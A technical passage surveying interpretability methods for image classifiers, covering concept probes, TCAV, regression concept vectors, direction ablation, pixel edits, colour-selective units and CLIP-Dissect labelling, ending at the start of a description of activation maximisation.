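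Crabbé and van der Schaar compared linear probes with curved regions on a two-layer MNIST classifier, using four concepts: loops, vertical lines, horizontal lines and curvature. They trained each probe on 200 positive and 200 negative images, tested it on 100 held-out images, and repeated this ten times. The curved regions were clearly more accurate than the linear probes, and the gap was wider in the deeper layers. They explain that early layers have many more activations than there are examples, which makes a linear boundary easy to find, while the narrower late layers have too few dimensions for a linear probe to separate the examples as well.

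Bíla and Farkaš (2025), in *In Search of Meaning*, applied the method to every hidden layer of a three-layer MNIST classifier, again with four visual concepts. They also clustered the activations without labels and fitted a region to each cluster. The regions recovered the clusters more accurately than the human concepts. Bíla and Farkaš acknowledge that this is almost inevitable, because points in a cluster are near each other and the kernel measures nearness. Accuracy for both clusters and concepts rose towards the output, which they take as support for the hypothesis that a network gradually untangles its classes from layer to layer, so that concepts tied to those classes are untangled too. These are pilot results from small networks, with no untrained network for comparison.

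Layer-by-layer regions can reveal concepts that occupy several separate clusters and that a linear probe would miss or understate. But this flexibility makes class a more serious confounder. Crabbé and van der Schaar deliberately chose concepts that follow from the digit, so a layer that stored only the digit could still score perfectly, because the region for "loop" would cover the clusters of all the looped digits. In that case, accuracy would rise towards the output. For a property that varies within each class, the findings of Hermann and Lampinen suggest that accuracy could well fall towards the output.

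The method needs some adjustment for lightness, because it sorts examples into those inside and outside a region, while lightness comes in degrees. Crabbé and van der Schaar suggest splitting non-binary concepts into separate categories, which would mean dividing lightness into bands and ignoring their order. Kernel regression would keep the order, because it uses the same measure of closeness but predicts a number. If it did much better than a linear probe on the same layer, that would mean the layer encodes lightness nonlinearly. The pixel baseline would need the same kernel, because a flexible probe given enough images can learn to approximate lightness closely from the raw pixels, and the more of this computation the probe does, the less its score depends on the layer.

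## Testing whether the classifier uses the property

A hidden layer can carry information about lightness that the rest of the network does not use. If one activation in a layer equals lightness exactly but all its outgoing weights are zero, a probe on that layer would score a perfect 1, yet changing the activation could not alter any classification.

Graziani, Müller and Andrearczyk (2019), in *Interpreting Intentionally Flawed Models with Linear Probes*, measured the share of an image's pixels in each hue, such as blue, and probed for these shares in the image classifier InceptionV3. They trained it on pictures of textures, once with the correct labels and once with random ones. For blue, green and several other colours, the probes fitted about equally well in both networks. Random labels have nothing to do with colour, so a good fit doesn't show that colour helps to predict the classes.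 The network trained on random labels might still use colour to tell pictures apart while memorising their labels, a question that Graziani and colleagues left to future work. To answer it, an experimenter has to change the layer or the picture and measure the effect on the class score.

### The slope of the class score

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed a test based on very small changes to the layer, called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). They fit a linear classifier to the layer's activations, as in the stripes procedure described earlier, with random pictures as the examples without the concept. The concept vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and has length 1. Let g(h) be the score that the network gives a class when the layer's activations are h, before the final step that turns scores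 into probabilities. The sensitivity of the class to the concept, for an image x with activations h, is the directional derivative

S(x) = lim (g(h + εv) − g(h)) / ε as ε → 0, which equals ∇g(h) · v.

Backpropagation from the class score down to the layer gives the gradient ∇g(h), and its dot product with v gives the sensitivity.

For example, take a layer with two activations, a concept vector for lightness v = (0.6, 0.8), and a score for "coat" of g = 2h₁ − h₂². The gradient is (2, −2h₂), so S = 1.2 − 1.6h₂. Four coats with h₂ equal to 0.25, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 have sensitivities of 0.8, 0.4, 0.08 and −0.4. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images with a positive sensitivity:

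TCAV = (number of images in the class with S(x) > 0) / (number of images in the class).

The TCAV score here is 3/4 = 0.75. The coat with a sensitivity of 0.08 counts as much as the one with 0.8, because TCAV uses only the sign of the sensitivity.

The derivative describes only the effect of small steps. At h = (0.5, 0.5), the "coat" score is 0.75. A step of 0.1 along v raises it to about 0.78, as the positive sensitivity predicts, but a step of 1 lowers it to 0.51. Even when the "coat" score rises, the "coat" classification may not become more confident, because the "pullover" score may rise faster.

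Even a random set of pictures produces a concept vector. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the vector, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random pictures each time, and use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. The repetition is essential in the last hidden layer. If the class score is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, its gradient is the same for every image, so any direction that affects the class score has a TCAV score of exactly 0 or 1. A single fit would therefore give a random direction a score as extreme as a real concept's.

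Kim and colleagues tested two widely used classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3, and found that red mattered for classifying fire engines and stripes for classifying zebras. In one layer, "dotted" also had a high score for zebras, but it failed the significance test.

TCAV can miss a property that a classifier uses heavily but non-linearly. Suppose the score for "coat" is g = −(L − 0.5)², where L is lightness, so the score is highest at medium lightness. Coats with lightness 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have slopes of 0.6, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.6. The TCAV score is 0.5 and the average slope is 0, as expected for an irrelevant property. Plotting the slopes against lightness would show that the slope falls as lightness increases.

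### Regression Concept Vectors

In a 2018 study of breast tissue, Graziani and colleagues replaced the classifier with a linear regression for properties that come in degrees. This is the same kind of probe as the one for lightness. They scaled the resulting vector to length 1 and called it a Regression Concept Vector. The formula for sensitivity stays the same.

They also introduced a bidirectional relevance score, Br, which takes the size of the sensitivities into account:

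Br = R² × (μ / σ),

where μ is the mean of the sensitivities and σ their standard deviation. A poorly fitted vector gets a low score because of R², and inconsistent sensitivities lower the score because of σ. The four coats above have a mean sensitivity of 0.22 and a standard deviation of 0.51, so with an R² of 0.8 their Br would be about 0.35. Graziani and colleagues then divide every Br by the largest absolute value among the properties tested. The top property therefore always gets 1 or −1, however weak its effect.

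That makes the choice of properties important. Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues, in *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, acknowledge that choosing the concepts in advance biases the explanation towards what the user expects. Br also doesn't measure how much of the classifier's behaviour a property accounts for. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) describes a more direct check, predicting the model's output from the explanation alone and measuring the error.

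### Texture and shape in breast tissue

The classifier in the breast tissue study was a ResNet101, pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on more than 40,000 small patches of microscope images to separate tumour from healthy tissue. It classified about 92 per cent of validation patches correctly. Graziani and colleagues fitted the concept vectors on 300 other patches of breast tissue, in which annotators had outlined the cell nuclei, and computed sensitivities on 300 patches from the tumour dataset.

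They averaged six measures over the nuclei in each patch. Three describe shape: area, eccentricity (how elongated a nucleus is) and the Euler number (the number of connected pieces minus the number of holes). The other three describe texture and are calculated from how often pairs of grey levels occur side by side. Texture contrast is the average squared difference between neighbouring pixels' grey levels, so it differs from the global contrast defined earlier. Texture correlation measures how well one pixel's grey level predicts its neighbour's. Angular second moment (ASM) is high when a few pairs of grey levels dominate, as in a very uniform texture.

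*Concept attribution* (Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues, 2020) extended the analysis and reported R² at seven layers. The table gives R² at the first and last of these layers, with the activations either flattened into a single list or pooled by keeping each feature's maximum over the patch.

| Measure | First layer, flattened | Last layer, flattened | First layer, pooled | Last layer, pooled |
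|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Texture contrast | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| ASM | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Texture correlation | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.64 |

The 2018 paper concluded that the network learns these four measures in its early layers. The later figures only partly support this, since all four are easier to read from the last layer. The pooled scores for the first layer also depend on 64 activations and only 300 patches. A standard correction for the number of activations lowers the first-layer R² for texture contrast from 0.24 to 0.04. Ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, barely changed the pooled scores in the last layer (from 0.70 to 0.71 for ASM, for example). Eccentricity and the Euler number had low, unstable R² values, and Graziani and colleagues dropped them.

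The next table combines results from both papers. The correlations with the network's output and the p-values come from the 2018 paper, and the TCAV and Br scores come from the 2020 paper. The p-values are from t-tests over 30 repetitions that compare TCAV scores with 0.5 and Br scores with 0, at a significance level of 0.01.

| Measure | Correlation with output | TCAV | Br | p for TCAV | p for Br |
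|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture contrast | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Texture correlation | −0.30 | 0.01 | −1 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| ASM | −0.19 | 0.05 | −0.53 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Area | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Eccentricity | −0.15 | not reported | not reported | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Euler number | 0.15 | not reported | not reported | 0.01 | 1.0 |

Texture affected the classifier's output most. Moving the activations towards higher texture correlation or ASM shifted the output towards healthy tissue, and moving them towards higher texture contrast shifted it towards tumour. The 2018 scores for contrast (TCAV 0.75, Br 0.25) and correlation (TCAV 0.1, Br −1) were close to the later ones. Graziani and colleagues point out that these results agree with the grading system pathologists use, in which unusually dark nuclei are a warning sign.

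The results for contrast and correlation are less independent than they look. If each pair of neighbouring pixels is counted in both directions, texture contrast equals 2s²(1 − r), where s² is the variance of the grey levels and r is the texture correlation. At a fixed variance, higher correlation means lower contrast, so we would expect opposite signs even if the network used only one of the two. The evidence on area is also weak. About two thirds of patches had a negative sensitivity to area, yet its Br is positive, presumably because a minority of patches had large positive values.

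The Euler number shows a limit of the significance test. Graziani and colleagues report that the TCAV analysis failed to rule it out, although its R² averaged almost zero. Its TCAV p-value was 0.01, which is at the cutoff. Br ruled out the Euler number because the Br formula multiplies by R².

A simpler experiment in the 2020 paper shows how correlated properties can mislead. Graziani and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer to tell handwritten zeros from ones. As a check, they fitted vectors for the number of black pixels and the number of white pixels, which always add up to 784, and found that these pointed in exactly opposite directions. But the vectors for eccentricity and perimeter were also 174 degrees apart, although nothing in their definitions makes them opposites. Ones are elongated with short outlines, while zeros are rounder with longer outlines, so on these images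 either property predicts the other. Both vectors had an R² of 0.91, and their Br scores were 0.92 and −0.92. No test along these vectors can determine whether the network uses elongation, outline length or the shape of a zero.

The TCAV scores in that experiment were 1 for eccentricity and 0 for perimeter and area. The paper concludes that TCAV identified only eccentricity as relevant, but a score of 0 is as consistent across images as a score of 1. If the vectors come from the hidden layer's outputs, the architecture also guarantees a score of 0 or 1, because only a weighted sum and an S-shaped curve follow that layer.

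### Radiomic features

Radiomics turns medical scans into large sets of computed measures of shape, intensity and texture, so regression vectors suit it well. Yeche, Harrison and Berthier (2019), in *UBS*, used them to estimate how radiomic features affect a network's predictions. They also proposed a metric for comparing layers. Raw sensitivities are hard to compare across layers because a random direction of length 1 tends to align less closely with the gradient in a layer with more activations. According to the review *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis* (2020), they validated the metric on mammograms. Another review, *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021), describes using regression vectors to find which radiomic features matter when a network classifies calcifications and masses in mammogram patches.

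Graziani and colleagues also applied their method to an eye disease of premature babies, using measures of how curved, twisted and wide the retina's blood vessels are. With average pooling, R² reached 0.80 for vessel width. The measures in all of these studies are simple to compute once the relevant structure is outlined, but all of the studies have the problem of correlated properties. For example, wider vessels may also be more twisted.

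### Removing the concept direction

Direction ablation tests a larger change than a derivative does. It removes the whole component of the activations that lies along the concept vector:

h′ = h − (h · v)v.

The experimenter then runs the remaining layers on h′ and compares the class scores with the original ones. For the coat at h = (0.5, 0.5), the component along v is 0.7, so h′ = (0.08, −0.06) and the score drops from 0.75 to about 0.16. This large drop may not mean that the classifier relies strongly on lightness, because a layer that ends in ReLU never outputs −0.06, and later layers may respond unpredictably to values they never received in training. A smaller change is to set the component to its average over many images. If the average is 0.6, the activations become (0.44, 0.42) and the score is 0.70, a drop of only 0.05. The same direction can therefore seem very important or nearly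 irrelevant, depending on the value that replaces the component.

Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, applied ablation to a vision transformer trained to classify images. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and passes one vector per patch, here with 768 entries, through a series of blocks. The property was depth in indoor photographs, meaning the distance from the camera to whatever a patch shows. Removing the depth probe's direction increased the probe's average error by 49 to 165 per cent, depending on the layer. At layer 8, the error rose from 0.88 to 1.60 metres. Sanghavi reports that removing a random direction changed the error by less than 1 per cent, although the paper's table shows an increase of about 9 per cent at the input to the first block.

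This experiment measured how well a probe could read depth after the ablation. It did not measure class scores, so it provides no evidence that the classifier uses depth, as Sanghavi acknowledges. Algebra also nearly guarantees the result. A probe with weights w and constant b returns w · h + b for an activation h, and removing the direction of w makes w · h′ zero for the ablated activation h′. If the same probe reads the ablated activations, as the set-up implies, it returns b for every patch. Any probe that was better than a constant guess must therefore get worse, and how much its error increases depends on how bad a guess b is. A random direction in 768 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to w, so removing it should make little difference.

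A second experiment was more informative because the network's blocks ran after the change. Sanghavi took 20 pairs of pictures with very different depths, replaced only the depth component of one picture's activations with the other's, and probed later layers. After a swap at layer 8, the probe one layer later registered 76 per cent of the change, against 12 per cent after a swap at layer 1. Sanghavi takes the fading to mean that each block partly recomputes depth. It may also come from the probes, which read a different direction at each layer. Either way, the depth information in the middle layers influences later ones, though its effect on the classification remains unknown.

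Ablation can also fail to detect that the classifier uses lightness. A layer may store lightness along several directions, so the classifier can still use the others after one is removed. Fitting a new probe to the ablated activations would detect this. If the new probe still predicts lightness well, unchanged class scores are weak evidence that the classifier does not use it. Sanghavi suggests LEACE, which removes all the information about lightness that a linear probe could use, as a more thorough alternative.

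Ablation also can't determine whether a network needs the property to learn its task. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) makes this point about removing single units from trained networks, and recommends changing the training instead. *Learning Interpretable Microscopic Features of Tumor by Multi-task Adversarial CNNs* (2020) notes that regression vectors offer no way to discourage a network from learning an unwanted property, such as the staining of a tissue sample, so they can't help here. To test lightness, a researcher could retrain the classifier on garments that all have the same lightness and compare its accuracy with the original's.

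### Editing the pixels

Derivatives and ablation both assume that the probe's vector is the direction in which the activations move when the property changes. That can be false even for a perfect probe. Suppose h₁ = L + A and h₂ = A, where L is lightness and A is the garment's area, and the class score is h₂, so the classifier uses area and ignores lightness. A probe that returns h₁ − h₂ reads lightness without error, and its concept vector is (1, −1) scaled to length 1. The class score has a slope of −0.71 along that vector for every image, so lightness appears to lower the class score. Ablation turns h₂ into A + L/2, so it also seems to show that the classifier uses lightness. But making the garment lighter changes only h₁, and the class score stays the same.

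Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, treat these as two directions, one along which a network writes a concept and one from which the concept can be read. In the example, the writing direction is (1, 0) and the reading direction is (1, −1). A simple way to find the writing direction is to edit the pixels of many garments to make them lighter, then average the resulting changes in activations. The slope of the class score along (1, 0) is zero, which is correct.

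A pixel edit can also test the classifier without a concept vector. The experimenter changes an image in steps and records the value of the concept function, the probe's reading and the class score at each step. If the reading follows the concept function while the class score doesn't change, the layer encodes the property but the classifier doesn't use it over that range. If the class score changes and the reading doesn't, the edit has probably altered something else that the classifier uses, or the probe relies on a proxy for the property.

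Scaling an image's brightness is the easiest edit, but it changes several properties at once. The table below shows three edits to the 4 × 4 garment from earlier, with the threshold at 0.5.

| Edit | Mean intensity | Lightness | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Every pixel scaled to 75 per cent | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 lowered to 0.7 and 0.4 raised to 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
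| The four brightest pixels raised to 1 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Scaling lowers all three measures, so a change in the class score could come from any of them. Lowering one pixel's value and raising another's by the same amount changes lightness without changing the mean, while whitening the brightest pixels changes the mean without changing lightness. A classifier that responds to the first edit but not the second is more likely to use lightness than mean intensity. The earlier Fashion-MNIST brightness experiment included no probe and no edits that separated brightness from related properties.

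Kim and colleagues used a pixel edit to check TCAV itself. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image. In one training set every caption named the right class, and in the others random words replaced a share of the captions. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions, where only a network that had relied on the object should do well. For cabs, accuracy and the TCAV score for the object stayed high whatever the share of wrong captions. For cucumbers, both rose as that share increased. This is good evidence that TCAV can track which concepts a network uses, but only for two classes and for concepts much easier to separate than lightness and mean intensity.

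*Developing Explainable Machine Learning Model using Augmented Concept Activation Vector* (2024) adds radiomic patterns to medical images of healthy patients and measures how the activations in two late layers change compared with those for diabetes cases. The paper suggests that the same method could test the effect of a pattern's brightness, size or position. A change in activations shows that the classifier uses the pattern only if it also affects the output, so the class score needs to be recorded too.

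An edit can produce an image unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier may react to that unfamiliarity rather than to the property. Small edits that stay within the range of lightness found in real garments of the same class reduce this risk, but they don't show which part of the network carried the effect. To find out, the experimenter can make the garment lighter, reset the layer's activations along the writing direction to their original values, and run the remaining layers. If the class score returns to its original value, the effect passed through that direction. If the reset barely changes the score, the classifier responds to the edit through some other part of the layer.

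## Single units that respond to colour and brightness

Unlike a probe, a single unit needs no fitting, because its activation is already one number per image. A researcher can look directly at the images that produce large activations. Most research on such units concerns colour, partly because colour is easy to remove from an image. In a convolutional layer, "unit" here means one filter, not its output at a single position.

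### Two ways to score colour selectivity

One score compares a unit's responses to colour images with its responses to greyscale copies. Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2022), in *Planckian Jitter*, use a version that they credit to Ivet Rafegas and Maria Vanrell. They take the n image patches in a dataset that activate the unit most. Let wⱼ be the activation for patch j and w′ⱼ the activation for its grey copy, both divided by the unit's highest activation on any patch. The colour selectivity index is

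α = 1 − (w′₁ + … + w′ₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ).

Suppose a unit responds to four colour patches with 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, and to their grey copies with 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The sums are 3.5 and 2.1, so α = 1 − 2.1/3.5 = 0.4. A unit that responds equally to both versions scores 0, and one that stops responding without colour scores 1. Zini and colleagues call a unit highly colour selective above 0.25 and practically colour-blind below 0.1. The threshold for "highly selective" is lenient, since a unit at 0.25 keeps three quarters of its response when the colour is removed.

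The index is probably a little too high because it uses the patches with the strongest responses, and almost any change to those patches, in colour or otherwise, is likely to weaken the response. Shifting or blurring the patches slightly would show roughly how large this effect is.

The conversion to grey can also distort the score. A common formula weights red, green and blue by about 0.30, 0.59 and 0.11, to match how bright they look to people. A unit that adds the three channels would give 1 for a pure blue pixel and 3 × 0.11 = 0.33 for its grey copy, a drop of two thirds, although the unit ignores hue. Its top patches would be white, so its α would still be 0. But a unit that adds the channels within a shape that usually appears in blue could get a high α even though it also ignores hue. Converting to grey with an equal-weight average avoids this.

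*Color Representation in Deep Neural Networks* (Engilberge, Collins and Süsstrunk) scores a unit by its average activation over all colour images minus its average over the grey copies. α divides instead of subtracting and uses only the top images, so the two scores can differ greatly for the same unit. If a unit has an activation of 2 for one colour image in a hundred and 0 for the rest and for all grey copies, its average difference is 0.02, but its α is 1.

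The other approach measures an angle and needs no grey copies. Treat every pixel in the unit's top patches as a point whose three coordinates are its red, green and blue values. Greys lie on the diagonal from black (0, 0, 0) to white (1, 1, 1), called the intensity axis. Principal component analysis finds the direction u, of length 1, along which the pixels vary most. Its angle to the intensity axis is

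θ = arccos(|u₁ + u₂ + u₃| / √3).

If the pixels vary from black to white, θ is 0°. If they vary from black to pure red, u is (1, 0, 0) and θ is about 55°. If they vary from pure red to pure green, θ is 90°.

The angle describes a unit's top patches, while α describes how the unit's response changes when their colour is removed. A unit that detects the ladders on fire engines may have a large angle because its top patches are very red, yet respond just as strongly in greyscale. The angle can also miss an obvious colour unit. If all its top patches are the same flat red, the pixels don't vary and there is no main axis to measure.

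Neither score works for Fashion-MNIST because its images are already grey. Each image is identical to its grey copy, so α is 0 for every unit that responds at all, and every pixel lies on the intensity axis. A unit that scores 0 isn't necessarily a brightness unit, since it may respond to sleeves. To score units for lightness, a researcher could keep the formula for α but replace the grey copies with copies that have lower lightness and the same mean intensity, using the kind of pixel edit described in the previous section.

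### Colour units at different depths

VGG-M, an ImageNet classifier from 2014, has 1,888 units in five convolutional layers of 96, 256, 512, 512 and 512. By the greyscale index, about 40 per cent of the units in the first layer are colour selective, compared with 30 per cent in the second and around 20 per cent in the deeper layers. Because the layers get wider, the number of colour-selective units still rises from roughly 38 in the first layer to 77 in the second and 100 in each of the deeper ones. The view that colour belongs to early layers is often based on these older percentages rather than on the counts.

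VGG-M also depends on colour. Greyscale test images raise its error rate from 27.5 to 51.1 per cent, though some of that increase may be because the network was never trained on greyscale images.

The clearest change with depth is in what units combine colour with. Rafegas and Vanrell (2017), in *Color Representation in CNNs*, distinguish three levels. Early units encode colour along a few axes between opposite colours. Beyond the first layer, units respond to regions of a single colour, and together they cover the colour wheel quite finely. In deeper layers, colour is strongly entangled with shape, so units respond to coloured object parts, whole objects, or objects against particular surroundings. Such a unit would be a poor measure of colour proportion, because it may stay inactive on a picture full of the right red if the shape is wrong.

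Engilberge and colleagues found something similar in VGG-19, a deeper relative of VGG-M. They fed it 100 plain images, each filled with one fully saturated hue. Most colour-sensitive units had one or two preferred hues, even in deep layers, but some didn't respond to any of the plain images. Engilberge and colleagues presume that those units also need a shape or texture.

They counted 7.1 per cent of units as colour sensitive in every layer, with small variations. This is weak evidence against a decline with depth, because their cut-off makes a similar share in every layer nearly inevitable. They called a unit colour sensitive if its score was more than two standard deviations from zero, using the standard deviation of its own layer. With a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, about 5 per cent of units would pass in any layer, however weak their sensitivity. The average sensitivity fell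 with depth, while the units became more specific to particular classes. The fall in the average is also weak evidence, because the average uses raw activations, which can be on different scales in different layers.

Flachot and Gegenfurtner (2021), in *Color for object recognition*, studied AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19 and found high colour sensitivity in the last convolutional layer. They started from the patches with the strongest responses among 1.2 million images. This choice of images may explain part of the disagreement with Engilberge and colleagues, because a deep unit that responds to a rare coloured object barely affects an average over a whole dataset but is clearly sensitive to colour on its own top patches.

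### How training changes colour selectivity

Zini and colleagues compared units at the same depth in networks trained in different ways. Their networks learn by SimSiam, a self-supervised method, which needs no class labels. A program makes two randomly altered copies of a photograph, and the network learns to produce similar features for both. If the alterations change the colours, colour helps little in matching the copies, so training encourages the network to ignore it.

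The usual alteration, colour jitter, randomly changes hue, saturation, brightness and contrast, and a separate step sometimes removes the colour. A red flower may become blue or grey. Planckian jitter makes milder changes. It recolours the photograph as if the light came from a glowing body at 3,000 to 15,000 kelvin, which ranges from orange to bluish. It then adjusts brightness and contrast.

Zini and colleagues computed α for the units in the last layer. Default colour jitter left far fewer colour-sensitive units than Planckian jitter. Removing only the random greyscale step increased colour sensitivity considerably.

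They also tested whether the networks' features depended on colour. They trained a linear classifier on each network's features to recognise 102 kinds of flower, then removed the colour from the test images.

| Alteration in training | Accuracy in colour | Accuracy in greyscale |
|---|---|---|
| Default colour jitter | 92.7% | 89.5% |
| Planckian jitter | 89.0% | 21.4% |

The network with more colour-sensitive units lost 67.6 percentage points, and the other lost 3.2. This is only one pair of networks, but the unit scores and the effect on classification agree, and together they are better evidence than either alone.

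Colour units help most when shape is hard to see. On 32 × 32 pixel flower images, accuracy was 42.8 per cent with Planckian jitter and 30.0 per cent with default jitter. At 224 × 224 pixels, default jitter did slightly better, with 93.2 per cent against 90.3 per cent. Zini and colleagues suggest that larger images contain enough shape and texture to make colour less important. To check this, they shrank the large test images to 64 × 64 pixels and enlarged them again, which removes fine detail. Accuracy fell to 49.2 per cent with default jitter but only to 70.1 per cent with Planckian jitter.

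Both kinds of jitter vary brightness, which could make both networks less sensitive to it, but Zini and colleagues didn't score units for brightness. Anyone looking for lightness units in a classifier should check whether its training included random brightness changes. If it did, a low count may be due more to those changes than to the classification task.

### Labels for units in vision transformers

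*From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková et al., 2025) is the most detailed recent comparison across depths. Early convolutional units can hardly recognise whole objects because they take input from only a small part of the image. A vision transformer can combine information from the entire image in its first layer, so it could in principle detect objects there. Dorszewski and colleagues tested this on four models with the same architecture of 12 blocks and 768 output units per block.

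The models differ in their training. One learned from class labels, and CLIP learned to match pictures with captions. DINOv2 and the masked autoencoder (MAE) learned from pictures alone. The MAE did so by filling in hidden parts of the pictures.

To label the units, Dorszewski and colleagues used a method called CLIP-Dissect, which works in three steps:

1. A separate CLIP model scores how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each of 113,305 images.
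2. The network under study processes the same images, and the program records every unit's activations.
3. For each unit, the program picks the word that best fits the images with the highest activations.

The score in the last step is, in simplified form,

score(c) = log p(c | B) − λ log p(c),

where c is a word, B is the unit's set of top-activating images, p(c | B) is how well the word fits those images, and p(c) is how well it fits images in general. The second term, weighted by λ, penalises words that would suit almost any picture.

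Not every unit gets a convincing label, so Dorszewski and colleagues kept only the units that scored above the average for their layer, about 310 to 330 of the 768 in each. These units' labels used 1,450 different words, which the researchers sorted into categories with two chatbots and then corrected by hand. Of these words, 45 were for colours and 74 for textures and materials.

In all four models, colours were the largest category in the first layer, and their share shrank steadily to almost nothing in the last. Textures and materials were most common in the early and middle layers, peaking at almost half of the autoencoder's labelled units. Objects, animals and plants dominated the late layers. Early labels were also more repetitive. In the first layer of the model trained on class labels, 19 units were labelled "green", while most words in the late layers appeared only once or twice.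 ResNet50, a convolutional network, followed much the same order.

Dorszewski and colleagues then fine-tuned three of the models, all but the autoencoder, by training them further to distinguish either 200 species of bird or eight types of blood cell. Fine-tuning on either task reduced the number of different labels in the late layers and increased the share of colour labels. For blood cells, texture labels also became more common, while labels for objects, activities, animals and plants declined. For birds, the category that includes animals grew only slightly on average. CLIP accounted for much of that growth, while DINOv2 hardly changed, although it was the most accurate on birds, at 87 per cent. So colour labels can increase again when colour is useful for a task, which fits the results of Zini and colleagues.

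The study has no untrained network to compare with its first-layer result, and it needs one. An early unit with random weights may well respond most to large areas of a single strong colour, because many pixels push its weighted sum in the same direction. CLIP-Dissect might label such a unit "green" even though the network was never trained. Random weights are a harder way to explain the rise of object labels in late layers.

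### Does colour belong to early layers?

Units whose top images are best described by a colour word are concentrated in the early layers of all four transformers and of ResNet50. The common claim that networks process colour in early layers and objects in late ones therefore holds up well as a description of labels.

Late units may still respond to colour without being labelled as colour units, because CLIP-Dissect gives each unit only one word, and each word belongs to only one category. Engilberge and colleagues found a unit in the last convolutional layer of VGG-19 that preferred yellow and whose top images were all yellow buses. It would count as an object unit if labelled "bus" and as a colour unit if labelled "yellow", though it may need both. As colour becomes entangled with shape, units can therefore move from the colour category to the object category without becoming less sensitive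 to colour. This could explain why almost no late units in transformers have colour labels, while 20 per cent of deep units in VGG-M are colour selective. Testing this would require computing α for the transformer units that Dorszewski and colleagues labelled.

The number of colour-sensitive units in a layer depends on training as well as depth. The last layer can contain many or few, depending on whether training encouraged the network to ignore colour. Units that respond to colour alone are mostly in early layers, but units that respond to coloured things can occur in late layers if colour helps with the task. A layer with no colour-selective units could still carry colour in a combination of activations that a probe could read.

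### What top-activating images leave out

A label drawn from top-activating images describes a unit's strongest responses, which may be a tiny fraction of all its responses. In *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024) looked beyond the strongest responses for 64 units in the last hidden layer of a scene classifier. For each label, they collected images that showed the labelled thing and images that didn't, and counted how many of each activated the unit.

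| Label | Images with the labelled thing, any activation | Images without it, any activation | Images without it, above 40% of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central reservation | 95.5% | 85.0% | 19.7% |
| Skyscraper (unit 22) | 99.4% | 54.9% | 1.0% |
| Buffet | 83.6% | 32.7% | 3.7% |

The "central reservation" unit responds to nearly every picture of the strip between two carriageways, but also to 85 per cent of pictures without one, so its activation is almost no evidence that the strip is present. A higher cut-off helps, and so does requiring several units to be active at once. Three "skyscraper" units were active together for 95.4 per cent of pictures with skyscrapers and 29.1 per cent of those without.

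Dalal and colleagues treat the percentage of pictures without the labelled thing that still activate a unit as the chance that a detection is wrong, which understates how often detections are wrong. The "buffet" unit exceeds 20 per cent of its maximum for 12.4 per cent of pictures without a buffet. Suppose one picture in a hundred shows a buffet and the unit detects all of them. In 10,000 pictures there would be 100 correct detections and about 1,225 false ones, so about 92 per cent of detections would be wrong. The percentage of pictures without a buffet that exceed the cut-off also varies between datasets, and was 25.8 per cent on a second set of images.

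The yellow-bus unit's top images, which all show buses, are similarly unrepresentative of its overall activity. Engilberge and colleagues measured how unevenly each unit's activity was spread over 20 object classes, from 0 (equal) to 1 (all in one class), and this unit scored 0.22. If the other 19 classes had equal shares, buses would account for only about 26 per cent of its activity.

Colour and lightness are much easier to check in this way than a concept such as "buffet". Dalal and colleagues needed paid workers to complete the annotations of 1,050 images, whereas for a unit labelled "green", a program can compute the green proportion of all 113,305 images and plot it against the unit's activation. If the unit measures greenness, activation should rise across the whole range of green proportions. If it detects lawns, very green images of other things will have low activations. The same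 plot for lightness in Fashion-MNIST would show whether a unit tracks lightness or only has a few light garments among its top-activating images. This distinction also matters when top-activating examples are used to check generated images.

The plot should also include the lowest activations. One VGG-19 unit responded to nearly every hue except one. Its top images would suggest no colour preference, but a low activation indicates that one colour. In transformers, the output of a block's last layer can be negative, and later layers can use a strongly negative value as well as a strongly positive one. A unit with its highest activations on green images and its lowest on red ones encodes a contrast between the two colours, but CLIP-Dissect would label it "green".

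## Generating an input that maximises a unit or a probe

A dataset search can only return pictures already in the dataset. If the light garments that activate a unit most are all T-shirts, we can't tell from them whether the unit responds to lightness or to T-shirts. Activation maximisation instead creates a new picture by changing pixels until the activation is high. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) argue in *Feature Visualization* that this helps separate what causes an activation from what merely occurs alongside it. However, unconstrained optimisation mostly produces noise, and many of the constraints that remove the noise also affect brightness or colour.

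*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) traces the idea to neuroscience. In the 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat many images while recording from a cell in its visual cortex, and found that the cell fired for edges at a particular angle. Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio and others introduced the version for artificial networks in 2009, with hardly any constraints on the image. Most later work has been about which constraints to add.

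### The algorithm

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a target T(x), a number that the network or probe computes from an image x.
2. Choose a starting image, either random noise or a real picture.
3. Compute the gradient of T with respect to the pixels, keeping the network's weights fixed.
4. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image and apply any constraints, such as clipping each pixel to the range from 0 to 1.
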